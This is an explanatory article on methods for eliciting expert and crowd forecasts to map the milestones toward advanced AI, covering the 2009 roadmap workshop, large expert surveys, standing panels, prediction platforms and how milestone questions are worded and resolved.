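# Eliciting expert opinion through online platforms and crowds to map the paths of AI development

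## What mapping the paths to advanced AI means, and why platforms were proposed

Mapping the paths to advanced AI means working out which technical achievements lie between present AI systems and far more capable ones, in what order they are likely to arrive, and which of them make others possible. No accepted theory of intelligence answers these questions, so people mostly ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgments, often as probabilities, from people who know a subject. Here the experts judge milestones, which are specified technical achievements whose occurrence someone can check, such as a score on a test. Most maps end with human-level AI, which can do what people can across most mental tasks. Much of the older literature uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, and definitions vary between studies.

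An early attempt to map the paths to advanced AI brought a small group of experts together in person in 2009, but it disappointed its organizers. Ten years later, two researchers suggested collecting judgments online from many more people.

### Dates, lists and maps

The most common question about advanced AI is when it will arrive. In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked specialists at an AGI conference this question, using a questionnaire adapted from earlier expert elicitations, as Baum explains on the *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*. Participants gave a range of dates for each milestone. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* plots these ranges. One participant seems to have taken "best guess" to mean something other than the midpoint of their own probabilities.

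Answers of this kind are date forecasts. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, objected that such forecasts typically focus on human-level AI alone, and that this is a poor target. AI already far exceeds people at some things, and anyone worried about jobs needs to know about systems that are less capable than people, more capable, or capable in different ways. Brundage also thought that a plausible order in which tasks will become easy to automate could help the public and policymakers, even without dates.

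A milestone list names developments to watch for without predicting when they will happen. It does not show how the milestones are connected, so someone who sees six out of ten reached cannot tell whether the other four are close.

A causal map adds arrows to a list of milestones to show which ones help bring about others. Suppose an arrow runs from "remembers what it learned last month" to "runs a small business unaided". Progress on memory should then raise anyone's estimate for the business milestone, and a long stall in memory research should lower it, unless the map has another route that bypasses memory. A list alone supports neither inference. However, arrows are harder to check than dates, because people can still dispute whether one achievement helped cause another long after both have happened.

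The most obvious use for a map is early warning. If a worrying capability has known precursors, they are worth watching. A map can also help with planning research. In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) argue that a map can reveal dead ends, let a field compare the costs and risks of different routes, and expose a bias toward work that produces results soon.

Maps also bear on the timing of policy. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) describe a scientific problem's "surface area", meaning how readily people can split it into parts and work on them all at once. In 1932 the United States probably could not have built an atomic bomb by 1935, however much it spent, because nobody knew what the parts were. By 1942 physicists had a list of sub-problems, such as isotope separation and explosive lenses, and money could speed up the work. If AI research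 reaches the same stage, a government could shorten the remaining distance by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took about 0.4 percent of US GDP. Its reasons for cooperating with rivals could then weaken suddenly. Levin and Maas therefore want researchers to track how close the field is to a clear roadmap. In 2020 no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they took as a sign that nobody yet saw a clear route, but funding has long since passed that level. Their argument also implies a risk in mapping, because a convincing public map might help start the race it was meant to warn about.

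### The 2009 workshop

In October 2009, Itamar Arel and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, brought a group together at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to make a roadmap. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), the organisers picked 13 experts because human-level AI was their main research. The resulting report, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), has twelve authors.

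A technology roadmap normally shows a single run of milestones from a known start to an agreed result, but Adams and colleagues began with neither. For the result, they chose a goal proposed by Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, of a general system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do for pay. Rival approaches to AI assume different first steps, so for the start they used a human child's development from birth to adulthood.

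That gave the map its two axes. The vertical axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described what an individual child can do at each stage. Up to the age of two, a child learns to sense and move. From two to six, it can hold images and words in mind but cannot yet coordinate them logically. It then learns to reason about classes and numbers, and from adolescence it can reason about hypothetical cases. The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who described the same development through the child's interactions with other people. The child internalizes speech as thought, other people help it do slightly more than it could alone, and its culture provides tools such as books and computers.

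Before the meeting, participants submitted scenarios, each combining tasks with an environment to do them in. The group placed seven of these on the grid. The positions below follow Gruetzemacher and Paradice's description.

| Scenario | What the system must do | Position on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn a wide range of games, some of them new to its developers, from picture, sound and score | Spans every level |
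| Preschool learning | Show a young child's kind of understanding, as a robot or a virtual character | Lower middle |
| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, or put a film sequence into words | Lower middle to high |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass the children's tests | Middle to high |
| School learning | Make a student's progress in a real high-school class, through a virtual-reality link | Middle to high, with more use of cultural tools |
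| Wozniak test | Enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee | High, but short of human level |
| Nilsson's employment test | Learn the jobs that people do for pay | The far corner |

The coffee task came from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever manage it. The participant who proposed it explained the reasoning in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account written within days of the event for Foresight, a group that promotes thinking about future technology. A team could hand-code most of the skills, but building a coffeemaker into the robot would be far cheaper. So the only economical reason to attempt the task is to build a machine that can learn any household chore.

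Adams and colleagues set out the scenarios on a grid with no specific routes between them, only a rising demand for cognitive development. They also listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, reasoning and social interaction, but decided against ordering them. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often want perception and movement first, with language and inference later, while researchers in logic-based AI tend to prefer the reverse. Any fixed order would have favoured one research programme over others, and the group wanted collaboration. For much the same reason, they doubted that a competition could cover the whole roadmap, since its rules would have to rank the tasks.

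Leaving the order of developments out of the grid was a sensible way to keep a small, divided field talking, but it removed the most important information from the map. The experts disagreed about that order, and a record of what each expected to come first, and why, would have been more informative than the grid.

The report offers a rough gauge of progress. A system that did well in several scenarios, on tasks covering a quarter of the competence areas, would be interesting. Covering half would be very substantial progress, and at 90 percent its makers could fairly say they were almost there. Adams and colleagues concede that their list of competences is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. They also recognized that a team might pass a long list of tasks by combining many narrow programs and switching between them.

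They nonetheless called the result an initial road map and invited others to fill it in. Goertzel later gave a gloomier account in two books, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice relate. The aim had been to set step-by-step milestones along an agreed path, but participants tended to argue for roadmaps that matched their own research and could agree on very little. The disappointed organisers ended up comparing human-level AI to a peak in a mountain range, with many ways up and no way to tell from below which is easiest.

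Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, observe that researchers broadly accept several tests for human-level AGI, such as a robot getting through university, but disagree about tests for partial progress. Some think only an already advanced system could do the coffee task. Others think a clever team could game it with special-purpose tricks, and it would take years of trying to find out who is right.

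Their explanation is that general intelligence may depend on many parts working together. For example, a system might have human-level ability with all ten of its components, be badly impaired with eight, and do almost nothing with six. Suppose also that, for any single task, some simple special-purpose program outperforms the six-component system. Such programs would then be the first to pass every intermediate test, without being a step toward general intelligence, and observers would learn almost nothing from milestones until the end. If that were true, no method of asking experts could make the intermediate milestones informative.

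Goertzel and Wigmore say they have proved nothing, and later developments count against the strong form of the idea. Gruetzemacher and Paradice point out that the language models that could handle elementary reading comprehension by 2019 did so without tuning for the specific task. Systems with partial generality had partial, measurable abilities. The observation about the experts has held up better. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, still found measures of partial progress controversial, while tests for the end goal seemed fairly straightforward.

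### The 2019 proposal

Ross Gruetzemacher and David Paradice, who worked on information systems at Auburn University's business school, took up the question a decade after Knoxville. They objected that the 2009 map set milestones on a grid without a directed graph, in which arrows join the points. They also thought its method, technology roadmapping, was a poor fit for a goal with many intersecting routes, though it has served bodies such as the Semiconductor Industry Association well. The milestones had also become dated. By their count, advances in game playing called 43.75 percent of the drawn map into question, and advances in language models arguably brought the total to more than half. They warn that it would be extreme to read this as the share of the distance covered, and equally extreme to ignore it.

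When systems reach a milestone within ten years, the milestone may be out of date, but it may also have been well chosen. In their companion paper, Gruetzemacher and Paradice mention the same advances and call the 2009 roadmap a much better guide to progress than forecasts had been, though they give no scores to support the comparison.

I̶t is also hard to learn much from a single failure.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice call the unsuccessful workshop the best evidence for trying new techniques, but it could have failed for several reasons. The group was small, its members had rival programmes to defend, the method required a single path, and the subject had no settled theory. According to Foresight, the main problem was that nobody really knew how intelligence works or which of its pieces are essential. Asking 500 people online does not remove that problem, although it may show more honestly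 how far they disagree.

Their main remedy was scenario mapping, a family of techniques for drawing many possible futures as a network. Their secondary proposal was to use platforms to collect the expert opinion needed to build such a network, and they made two suggestions.

One proposal was a large online Delphi, a method in which anonymous experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. A commercial scenario-planning technique already used Delphi with up to 500 experts, and the software could be bought. Gruetzemacher and Paradice liked that Delphi studies usually draw on many disciplines, which the Knoxville group had done to a lesser degree.

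The other was a public wiki, built on MediaWiki, the free software that runs Wikipedia. Contributors would describe every known architecture for human-level AI, along with modules and other components, and link them where appropriate. If enough people used it, researchers could derive a taxonomy of types of human-level AI directly from the pattern of links, or use the pattern as input to a scenario exercise. The pair also hoped that platforms would combine the knowledge of people who work on AI safety with that of people who try to build human-level AI.

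Both ideas fit the problems that arose in Knoxville, though the paper does not explain how in detail. Experts who answer anonymously have less of a public position to defend, and any one research programme has less influence on a panel of hundreds. A wiki can give each rival architecture its own page without requiring anyone to agree. But a wiki of components records what designs contain, which does not by itself show which achievements lead to others. It also depends on volunteers to contribute.

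Gruetzemacher and Paradice tested neither suggestion and presented the paper as a call for discussion. Their own next step was an offline workshop on scenario mapping, which they tried once with early-career researchers. In the companion paper reporting that trial, they urge others in the field to attend a fuller version, ideally with 15 to 20 experts using sticky notes and coloured ribbon on a wall over two days. The case for doing this work online therefore depends on evidence that other people gathered, often for other purposes.

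### The steps of an elicitation

An online elicitation that is meant to end in a map runs roughly as follows.

1. The organisers decide whom to ask. In 2009 this choice alone brought in most of the later disagreement.
2. They turn each milestone into a question, with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how the question is settled. "Makes coffee in a stranger's house" needs a good many of these.
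3. Participants answer, see one another's reasons and revise.
4. A formula combines the answers into one forecast, and when the outcome is known the organisers score it.
5. Somebody draws the arrows, using what participants said about which milestones help bring about which. The Knoxville group stopped short of this.
6. Participants put probabilities on the map, including conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another has happened.

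Mistakes at one step carry over to later steps. If two experts interpret a milestone differently at the second step, their disagreement at the sixth may come from that difference rather than from different views about AI.

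## Who takes part in panels and crowds

Organisers of an elicitation first decide whom to ask. Online, they usually write to everyone who meets a criterion, recruit a panel and survey it repeatedly, or open a website to anyone. Each method misses different people, and making the crowd larger does not fix this.

### Writing to every published author

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023.

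Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues built the 2023 list for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* from everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 people on it. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, and 15 percent of the people at the rest responded.

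The team had to work to get even a 15 percent response rate. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team paid everyone. They also sent an announcement beforehand and several reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have less reason to opt in or out. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) drew on a similar list of conference authors and also used a neutral invitation, and 6.2 percent of recipients took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a rate of 4 percent for another large survey of AI researchers.

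AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team used the same six venues, wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, a response rate of 10 percent. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580.

The survey team thinks such a list probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. A list of AI authors also consists of people who chose AI as a career, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that this may favour those who are optimistic about the field's potential.

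Other people are on the list but do not answer. Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 round. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84 percent. Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates, but this is hard to reconcile with the figure for industry.

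These gaps matter only if the missing people would have answered differently. Most of the characteristics had no significant link to the forecasts, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. (The survey defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.) If more people from Asia had responded, the survey's forecast would probably have been earlier.

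Researchers can easily look up the jobs and regions of people who don't respond to a survey, but not their opinions, and some people may decline because they think the questions are foolish. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe this problem in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. Two of them expected advanced AI earlier than their group did, and the third gave an estimate between the group's median and its mean. Three replies are too few to show whether non-respondents held different views, but few other surveys of AI experts have tried to find out.

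The same survey shows how uneven response rates can skew a pooled result. Its organisers wrote to four groups, and the response rate ranged from 10 percent in a Greek professional association to 65 percent among people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, which the organisers had helped to run. The conference-goers made up 20 percent of the people invited but 42 percent of the responses. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AI that could do most human professions was 2040, the same as the pooled median, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050.

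AI Impacts has better evidence against one form of selection bias, in which people alarmed about AI are more likely to answer its survey. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was the same among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such AI, so it did not depend on those who had thought about them a lot. This does not show how dismissive people who never replied would have answered. About 15 percent of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished. Any serious bias would therefore have arisen before people started answering.

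### Recruiting a standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people about once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's three groups. One consists of superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy, mostly from tournaments on geopolitical questions.

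| Group | Number | How the institute found them | Pay per survey | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | Citation counts, top conference papers, staff lists of AI companies and policy institutes, referrals | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 67 invitations through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of them | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| US public | About 1,400 | About 2,600 initial invitations to committed participants in its earlier studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

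On top of these payments, the institute gives prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued reasons. Superforecasters spend twice as long on each survey as the experts do and receive half as much money.

The experts are 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for prominent people because it wanted those policymakers would be most likely to consult. This aim is narrower than the Expert Survey's, but it brings in economists and policy researchers whom a list of AI papers would miss.

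Industry was again the hardest group to reach. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's full list, 57 (3.5 percent) completed at least one survey, compared with 11 percent of policy professionals. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of the experts first targeted but 8 percent of respondents. Some lab employees may know of unreleased results that they cannot discuss. Those who do can decline to take part, or take part but leave the most useful evidence out of their written reasons.

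People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, made up 28 percent of respondents but only 14 percent of the target. Murphy and colleagues defined these ties loosely, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

They corrected for such gaps with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to answers from over-represented ones, until the panel resembles the target list on characteristics such as age, continent and employer. The main results hardly changed, which is good evidence that the surplus of Effective Altruists did not drive them. It is weaker evidence that the absence of some lab employees had little effect, because raking assumes that those who answered think like those who did not.

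Weighting also cannot correct an error that most of the panel shares. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33 percent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

A standing panel also loses members. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second rounds, then by only 4 percent between the second and third.

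The samples are also geographically uneven. Sixty percent of the experts LEAP first targeted live in North America, as do 67 percent of those who responded. The Expert Survey is more balanced. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts by region of first degree for roughly 1,600 respondents. Of these, 624 took that degree in Asia, but only 72 took it outside Asia, Europe and North America.

### Letting anyone answer

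On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone with an account can give probabilities on questions that are later settled, and can revise their forecasts as news comes in. Nobody sends invitations, so researchers can't calculate a response rate or study who declined. Users choose whether to join and which questions to answer, so those forecasting AI are presumably people who find it interesting. They may expect more from AI than equally knowledgeable people who never visit the site.

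Self-selected participants can give very different answers from surveyed experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard, using a question adapted from the 2023 Expert Survey. Before the event, their median answer for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Self-selection does not account for all of that gap, since the wording and answer format differed and more than two years had passed.

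It is unknown how much Metaculus forecasts depend on who takes part. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Metaculus median of 2039 for general AI, while their own respondents that year gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. The two targets were defined differently, so the eight-year gap could come from who answered, the wording or both.

One advantage of an open platform over an anonymous survey is that people answer many questions over time under the same account, so the platform can track their accuracy. Good Judgment Inc. uses its public site, Good Judgment Open, to find new superforecasters.

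### Telling who is good at it

Organisers usually choose experts by their credentials, which show that a person knows the subject but not that they can put sensible probabilities on the future. Grace and colleagues note that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Credentials also do not separate people by outlook. In the same survey, citation counts had no significant effect on when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence.

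Past accuracy is a better guide, but at the start no forecaster has a track record. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied this "cold start" problem in two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The agency assigned forecasters to research teams at random, so no team could win by recruiting better people. Each team had six to eight months to find the skilled forecasters among those it was given.

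Himmelstein and colleagues gave their forecasters psychological tests before the forecasting began. Intelligence test scores consistently predicted accuracy, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results came in. An organiser can therefore use tests to weight people in the first weeks and then rely increasingly on their records. Another way to start is Cooke's method, in which experts answer factual questions from their field and say how confident they are. The organiser can then check their calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

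A simple average of past accuracy can mislead, because forecasters choose their questions and some questions are easy. Forecasting also gets easier as the closing date approaches, so someone who only answers late will look skilled. Himmelstein and colleagues dealt with this by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the chance that person $j$ gets question $i$ right is

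$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $b_i$ the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ how sharply the question separates strong from weak answerers. Take a question of average difficulty ($b = 0$). An average person ($\theta = 0$) has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. A more skilled person ($\theta = 1$) has a 73 percent chance if $a = 1$, and 95 percent if $a = 3$. A success on the sharper question is therefore better evidence of skill. The version for forecasting replaces right and wrong with accuracy scores and allows for how early each forecast came. It identified skill better than the simpler measures that many earlier studies had used.

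People who accurately forecast events a few months away may not be good at judging AI milestones 20 years away. LEAP includes both short-range and long-range questions, partly so that the institute can see whether people who do well on the short-range questions hold distinctive views on the long-range ones.

### How many people are enough

LEAP's data give a way to estimate this. On many questions, experts state a range as well as a central forecast, so Murphy and colleagues could split the total variation in two:

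total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects 10 percent, another expects 30 percent, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance within the forecasts is 100. The central forecasts each lie 10 points from their midpoint of 20 percent, so the variance between them is also 100. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore contribute equally. In the real panel, across all the questions that allowed ranges, uncertainty within experts explained 49 percent of the variation and disagreement between them explained 51 percent.

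One expert's stated range therefore understates the spread of expert opinion. On average, it has about 70 percent of the spread of the whole panel's forecasts (the square root of 0.49). A small panel of like-minded people also understates the spread. Choosing members by profession may not fix this, since LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts as groups. Most of the disagreement is within professions, so an organiser who wants to capture it needs to look for people with different views.

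The split also shows how quickly the benefit of adding people shrinks. LEAP's experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The pooled forecasts had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and disagreement accounted for 47 percent of the variance, so the experts' central forecasts had a standard deviation of about 15 points. The average of a panel of $n$ people drawn at random from such experts will typically differ from the average of all of them by about $15/\sqrt{n}$ points.

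| Panel size | Typical sampling error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points |
| 13 (the Knoxville workshop) | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 1.5 points |
| 339 (LEAP's experts) | 0.8 points |
| 2,778 (the 2023 Expert Survey) | 0.3 points |

For a single question like this one, most of the gain comes from the first 50 or 100 people. Larger numbers still help organisers compare groups. With about 75 people in each group, a survey could easily miss a gap of less than roughly five points between two professions. Larger numbers also let a survey ask more questions, because each person can answer just a few. In 2023 the Expert Survey asked about 39 tasks and collected around 250 estimates per task, although each respondent was given only four.

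Adding people to a panel does not reduce each expert's uncertainty or remove selection bias. If differences between respondents and non-respondents shift the average by three points, a panel of 100 will typically be off by about 3.4 points and a panel of 1,000 by about 3.0. An organiser who can afford 1,000 answers might do better to invite fewer people and pay each more, since payment raised the response rate in the Expert Survey's pilot.

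## Turning a milestone into a question people can answer

The milestone "AI can do a programmer's job" is easy to understand but too vague to settle a bet on. Two forecasters might each give it a 60 percent chance by 2030, while one imagines a model that fixes bugs on request and the other imagines a software company with no programmers. Resolution criteria are meant to prevent this. Writing them involves several choices, each of which can change the question into something other than what people wanted to know.

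### From a phrase to a rule

The organiser first has to specify how well the system must do the work, at what cost, and whether it counts if a system could do the job but no employer uses it. In LEAP's first survey, Murphy and colleagues addressed these points for a question about AI progress up to 2030. They told panelists to consider what AI can do and ignore how widely people use it, because regulation and habit can delay adoption. A capability counted if a system was about as reliable as a human professional and its computing cost was no more than that professional's pay for the same amount of time.

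In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, allowing the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A system that matched a good accountant at three times the price would meet the 2026 cost limit but not the 2025 one.

The milestone next needs an observable test, and the same 2026 survey has a clear example. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model completes at a given success rate. The institute behind the survey asked when a model would reach 80 percent success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public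 by 2037.

The question is resolved using METR's published figure, so nobody has to argue about what counts. But the figure covers only the software tasks that METR chose, and a model could succeed at those even if firms still needed their programmers. The question also depends on METR publishing comparable figures for years. Careful organisers specify in writing how a question will be resolved if its source disappears or changes its method.

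A question can name a specific test and still be ambiguous. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If someone had asked whether a model would pass 90 percent by September 2026, the answer would have depended on which software the criteria specified.

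### One question about general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* has unusually careful criteria, but they still leave a lot to argue about. Its definition, intended to rely on established benchmarks, describes a single "unified" software system that can pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

| Test | What the system must do | What makes it hard to settle |
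|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | People must decide which tests are of that type |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90 percent on sentences whose pronouns make sense only with everyday knowledge | Little, since the data sets are public |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of human students, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data |
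| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this old Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Somebody has to bother to run the test |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest based on this test. In 2021 Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, and its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031. The question closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". The general AI question is less likely to end this way because it only requires a test of the same type as the Loebner Prize.

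The phrase "of the same type" leaves room for dispute, though. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Whether that counts as reliably passing depends on how hard the judges are supposed to try. A stricter Metaculus question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, leaves less doubt because it requires a two-hour conversation that can include images and audio, with judges instructed to probe.

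By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the criteria require a single model to pass every test. A newer model could probably pass all three, but someone would have to demonstrate it, and the fourth test, the Atari game, would still be unmet.

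In June 2026 the question was still open. About 1,700 people had forecast it, and the central estimate on Metaculus was June 2028. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 2026 to March 2032. Within three months, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It seems odd that such a system might be two years away from meeting a standard that most graduates could meet. This is probably because AI companies have little reason to have their systems play an old video game under these exact conditions. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what AI can do and whether anyone will run the test.

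They also have to predict how the question will be judged. The question resolves if someone demonstrates a qualifying system, or if its developers make a confident and credible statement that it qualifies. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The official date is when the system and its abilities first became public, so a system that a company kept secret would not count.

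Metaculus has since changed the title to ask about the first "weakly general AI system". The new title fits the criteria better, because a reader who saw only "Artificial General Intelligence" beside a date would have imagined a system that could do far more than pass four tests.

Leaving the term "AGI" undefined is worse. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. If a question resolved on statements like these, respondents would mostly be predicting what executives will say.

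A bet between Miles Brundage and the AI critic Gary Marcus takes a middle course. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. Requiring only eight of the ten gives the judges more to decide, but it prevents one eccentric test from holding up the result, as *Montezuma's Revenge* may be doing on Metaculus.

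The most important questions are often the hardest to settle. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. Questions with precise criteria have a different problem, which is that they reward people who study the fine print. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting closely, complains that platforms constantly catch people out on such details.

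An organiser can reduce the problem by asking several questions about the same milestone. For the programmer's job, these might cover METR's time horizon, the share of a company's code changes that its staff accept without edits, and the number of programmers in official employment statistics. It would also be informative if the time horizon rose quickly while employment hardly moved.

### Dates, probabilities and ranges

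Once the event is clear, the organiser has to choose what kind of answer to request. Someone with a complete view of a milestone would have a probability for every possible deadline. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that the milestone happens by year $t$. It can only stay level or rise as $t$ gets later. Nobody will fill in a whole curve, so surveys collect a few points on it, in one of two ways:

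- A fixed-years question names the year $t$ and asks for the probability $F(t)$.
- A fixed-probabilities question names a probability $p$ and asks for the year in which $F(t) = p$.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first Expert Survey, used two question formats. Some questions asked for the chance of an event within 10, 25 and 50 years. Others asked for the year by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Someone who believes there is a 50 percent chance by 2045 should express the same belief in either format.

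Asking people for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening may not work if they think it might never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI never reaches some milestone cannot name a year by which the probability of reaching it is 90 percent. A survey can avoid this problem by first asking whether the event will ever happen, or will happen by some distant date, and then asking when, assuming it does.

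Other milestones are quantities, such as a benchmark score at the end of next year. The organiser can divide the possible scores into bins and ask for the probability of each, or ask for quantiles. A 25 percent quantile of 60 means the respondent gives a 25 percent chance to a score of 60 or less.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared these formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a study of 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the closing value of the US dollar against the Russian rouble on a given day. In the bin format, people spread 100 percentage points over five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the quantile format, they gave values for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

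Quantiles measured forecasting skill more reliably than bins. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last rounds was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with bins. Accuracy in the three middle rounds explained 66 percent of the variation in accuracy in the first and last rounds with quantiles, and 17 percent with bins.

That is a good reason to prefer quantiles when looking for talented forecasters. It does not show that quantiles produce better forecasts, because a format can be consistent and still bias everyone's forecasts. Zhu and colleagues also had to score the two formats with different formulas, which may explain some of the gap. Their simulations suggest this, because when the outcome fell where most people expected it, the scores for bins bunched together and skilled and unskilled forecasters looked alike.

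Quantiles also confused some people. The five values should rise from the 5 percent point to the 95 percent point, but some participants entered them in reverse, and others entered values that rose and then fell, like a bell curve. Software can catch these errors as people type, but it will miss anyone who misunderstands the question and happens to enter rising numbers.

Respondents also need to be told what the percentages mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave each respondent either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. Before the fixed-date questions, the instructions explained that over 50 percent means "more likely than not" and that 0 percent means the respondent is certain the event will never occur. The respondents were AI researchers and members of the public. The researchers probably found these definitions obvious, but the definitions still rule out using 0 percent to mean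 "very unlikely".

### Small changes in wording

The two ways of sampling the curve are logically equivalent, but respondents answer them differently. The choice affected answers to every prediction question in the first Expert Survey, as it had in the pilot studies. Asking about fixed years tends to produce later dates than asking about fixed probabilities, a pattern Grace and colleagues also found in 2023.

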